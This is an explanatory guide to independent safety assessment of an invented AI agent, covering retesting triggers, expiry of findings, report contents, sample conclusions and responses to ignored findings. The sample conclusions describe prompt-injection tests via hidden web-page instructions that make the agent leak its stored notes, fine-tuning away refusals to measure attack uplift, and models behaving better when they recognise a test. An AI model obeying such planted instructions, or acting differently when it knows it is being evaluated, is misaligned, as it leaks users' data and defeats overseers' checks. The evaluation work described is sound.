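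The invented model is probably too weak for sophisticated scheming, but its developer could still hide ordinary faults by accident. A developer who changes the system every day and keeps whichever version passes the tests may end up keeping an unsafe version that passed by luck. If each unsafe version has a one in ten chance of passing, and the developer tries 30 of them in a month, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. The assessor should therefore keep a second set of tests that the developer never sees and run it only on versions intended for release.

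Apollo suggests that developers could start immediately by running a fixed set of tests written by an outsider and returning the transcripts. For the invented agent, 20 runs of six minutes each would take two hours of chip time and cost $5, or $150 if repeated daily for a month. The assessor could rerun the tests from a few randomly chosen days to check that the developer had reported them accurately.

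No outsider can fully reassess a system every day on a budget of $5,000. It is more practical for the developer to keep a private copy that changes daily and a public one that changes once a month. The developer can experiment on the private copy with dummy accounts, and the assessor can concentrate on each month's release candidate. But a system that keeps learning from its users would lose its main feature if it stayed unchanged for a month.

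### When a finding expires

A finding that was correct when it was made can later become wrong. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions on which it depends and lapse when one of them materially changes, or after a set time. They point to similar arrangements in information security and aviation, but admit there is no consensus on which changes to an AI system are large enough to matter. They also warn auditors not to overreact to small changes.

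UK AISI, the British government institute that tested GPT-6 Astra, lists changes after release that could justify new tests, including new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A newly published method that draws new abilities out of an old model could also be a reason to retest.

The developer and assessor of the invented project could agree on these triggers before testing starts:

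| Change | Effect on the finding |
|---|---|
| New weights or a different base model | It lapses, and the assessor repeats all the tests |
| A new tool, or permission to use real accounts | It lapses for the whole agent, but tests of the model alone remain valid |
| A changed prompt, filter or memory limit | The assessor repeats the tests that the change could affect |
| A serious incident | The assessor suspends it until someone finds the cause |
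| A newly published attack that fits the system | The assessor tries the attack and adds the result |
| A corrected spelling mistake on the website | None |

The finding should also have an expiry date, in case the developer doesn't notice or report a change. Three months seems reasonable for an agent that changes every month, although no research supports that exact figure. The assessor can put the date in the first paragraph, because people may still be sharing the report years later.

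### What a finding should state

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. If volunteers rated the invented agent's phishing emails as convincing, that would support a claim about how the emails look to volunteers, but it wouldn't establish how many people would give away their passwords.

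Even a careful measurement may not apply elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. The report therefore has to describe those settings:

- **Scope:** the exact claim or danger the assessor examined, and what they left out.
- **Version:** the hashes of the weights, code, prompts and starting notes, or the provider's name for a rented model and the dates of the tests.
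- **Access:** what the developer provided, for how long and on whose machine.
- **Tests:** what the assessor did, how many times, how hard they tried and what counted as a failure.
- **Refusals:** what the assessor asked for and didn't receive, with the developer's reason and the effect on the conclusion.
- **Assumptions:** what has to be true for the conclusion to hold, such as the public server running the tested version.
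- **Expiry:** the date and the changes that end the finding's validity.

METR began its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on its independence and a list of what OpenAI had provided. The list included API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. It did not include the weights, so readers can tell straight away what kind of testing was possible.

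Apollo's current work at OpenAI is a good example of a precise scope. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims it will assess, one of which is that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single confirmed attempt would refute that claim, whereas nobody could say what would refute "our models are safe". Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News, so its conclusions can't go beyond them.

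A long list of the access an assessor received can also make weak work look thorough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that outside evaluators' results are useful. In the invented project, an assessor who received all 16 gigabytes of weights but sent the model only ten questions would have only ten answers as evidence about the agent. The report should therefore state what the assessor did with each kind of access.

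Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also explain their reasoning, suggest fixes and confirm that any public summary is fair. They also recommend recording the company's objections. A lone developer may want to put only "independently assessed" on a website. The agreement should require the whole summary, including the expiry date, to appear beside those words.

### Three sample conclusions

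The results in these examples are invented. They show how an assessor might report on the invented agent with three different kinds of access.

**Black-box access**

> Between 4 and 15 January 2027, we tested version 1.0 of the agent through an account on the developer's server. In 300 separate runs, we showed it different web pages containing hidden instructions to reveal its stored notes. It did not reveal any of the facts we had planted in those notes. If real hostile pages resemble ours, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. We did not see the weights, code or training data, and could not confirm that the server ran the same version throughout. This finding expires on 15 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, prompts, tools or memory.

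The assessor can't conclude that the agent is secure, because 300 clean runs don't rule out rare failures or attacks unlike the ones tried. The conclusion also can't cover a downloaded copy, because its users can change the prompts. And the agent might have behaved better because it recognised the test, which is why Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access.

**White-box access**

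> Between 4 and 15 January 2027, we tested version 1.0 of the agent on our own machine. We had its weights and scaffold code and could search the fine-tuning data. The hashes are in the appendix. The scaffold presents text from web pages to the model as if the user had written it. Pages written to exploit this made the agent send out its stored notes in 3 of 40 runs. We advise against releasing the agent until the developer repairs this fault and someone retests it. We also fine-tuned copies of the developer's model and its base model to remove refusals. The developer's model then completed 32 of 100 computer-attack tasks and the base model 30. We found no clear evidence that the developer's fine-tuning made the model more useful to attackers, but our test was too small to rule out an increase of up to about 15 tasks in 100. We did not have the base model's training data and could not rule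 out a hidden backdoor. These findings expire on 15 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, code or tools.

The black-box and white-box results could both be true of the same agent. The specialist needed only 40 runs to succeed because the code showed where to attack, so 3 in 40 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter the fault.

The conclusion about computer attacks has to be weaker. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference, with 100 tasks per model, is from about 11 fewer tasks to 15 more. Reducing the upper end to 5 more per 100 would take about 1,800 tasks per model if the observed rates stayed the same. The assessor also can't call the weights harmless, since the base model may already be dangerous and the test covered only one kind of misuse.

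**Refused access**

> On 4 January 2027, we asked for the weights, the scaffold code and an account on the server. The developer refused all three, saying that the design was a trade secret, and declined our offer to examine the system on the developer's own machine under a confidentiality agreement. We read a 12-page description and watched a one-hour demonstration that the developer controlled. We did not test the system. We cannot say whether it is safe, whether it is an AGI or whether the demonstration showed the system described. Nobody should present this statement as a safety assessment.

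A refusal doesn't prove the system is dangerous, because the developer may really fear losing an invention. But where a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditing standards allow. In this case, the assessor offered a way to protect the secret. When advising others whether to rely on the agent, the assessor can reasonably treat any safeguard the developer wouldn't show as absent, but reporting its absence as fact would go too far.

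### If the developer ignores a serious finding

Even the largest developers often leave no public record of acting on outside findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

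The 86 per cent may include problems that a company repaired quietly or without crediting the evaluator, but outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from no repair. In a wider group of 211 adverse findings, the study documented a government policy response to 40, and only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in the food and aviation industries.

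A lone developer can agree to such procedures in the contract. For the leak of stored notes, the developer could promise to reply within three days, keep the agent offline until the repair is ready, and let the specialist retest it. If the developer disputes a finding, the assessor can print the objection beside it and ask another specialist to repeat the test.

If the developer still does nothing, the assessor's next step depends on who is in danger. While the agent is unreleased and uses only dummy accounts, refusing to endorse it and publishing the report may be enough. If people are already using it, the assessor should warn them quickly. The warning should explain how they can protect themselves but leave out the hostile pages that cause the leak.

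The assessor can also contact organisations with more power over the system. A website that hosts the weights can remove them, and the company that rents out the server or model can close the developer's account. A data protection authority may be able to act if the agent reveals personal information, and a national cybersecurity agency may help coordinate a warning about a flaw in the code. The EU's AI Office has strong powers over providers of general-purpose models, but the invented developer probably isn't one. Any of these organisations may decline to act on a report from an assessor it has never heard of, so the evidence should be easy to reproduce.

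A confidentiality agreement could make this legally risky. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will refuse the most dangerous work because a company might sue them over an honest report. Before testing starts, the assessor should insist on a clause that lets it warn users and authorities about a serious danger the developer hasn't fixed, and should have a lawyer check the clause. If the developer won't sign it, the assessor has a good reason to turn down the job.
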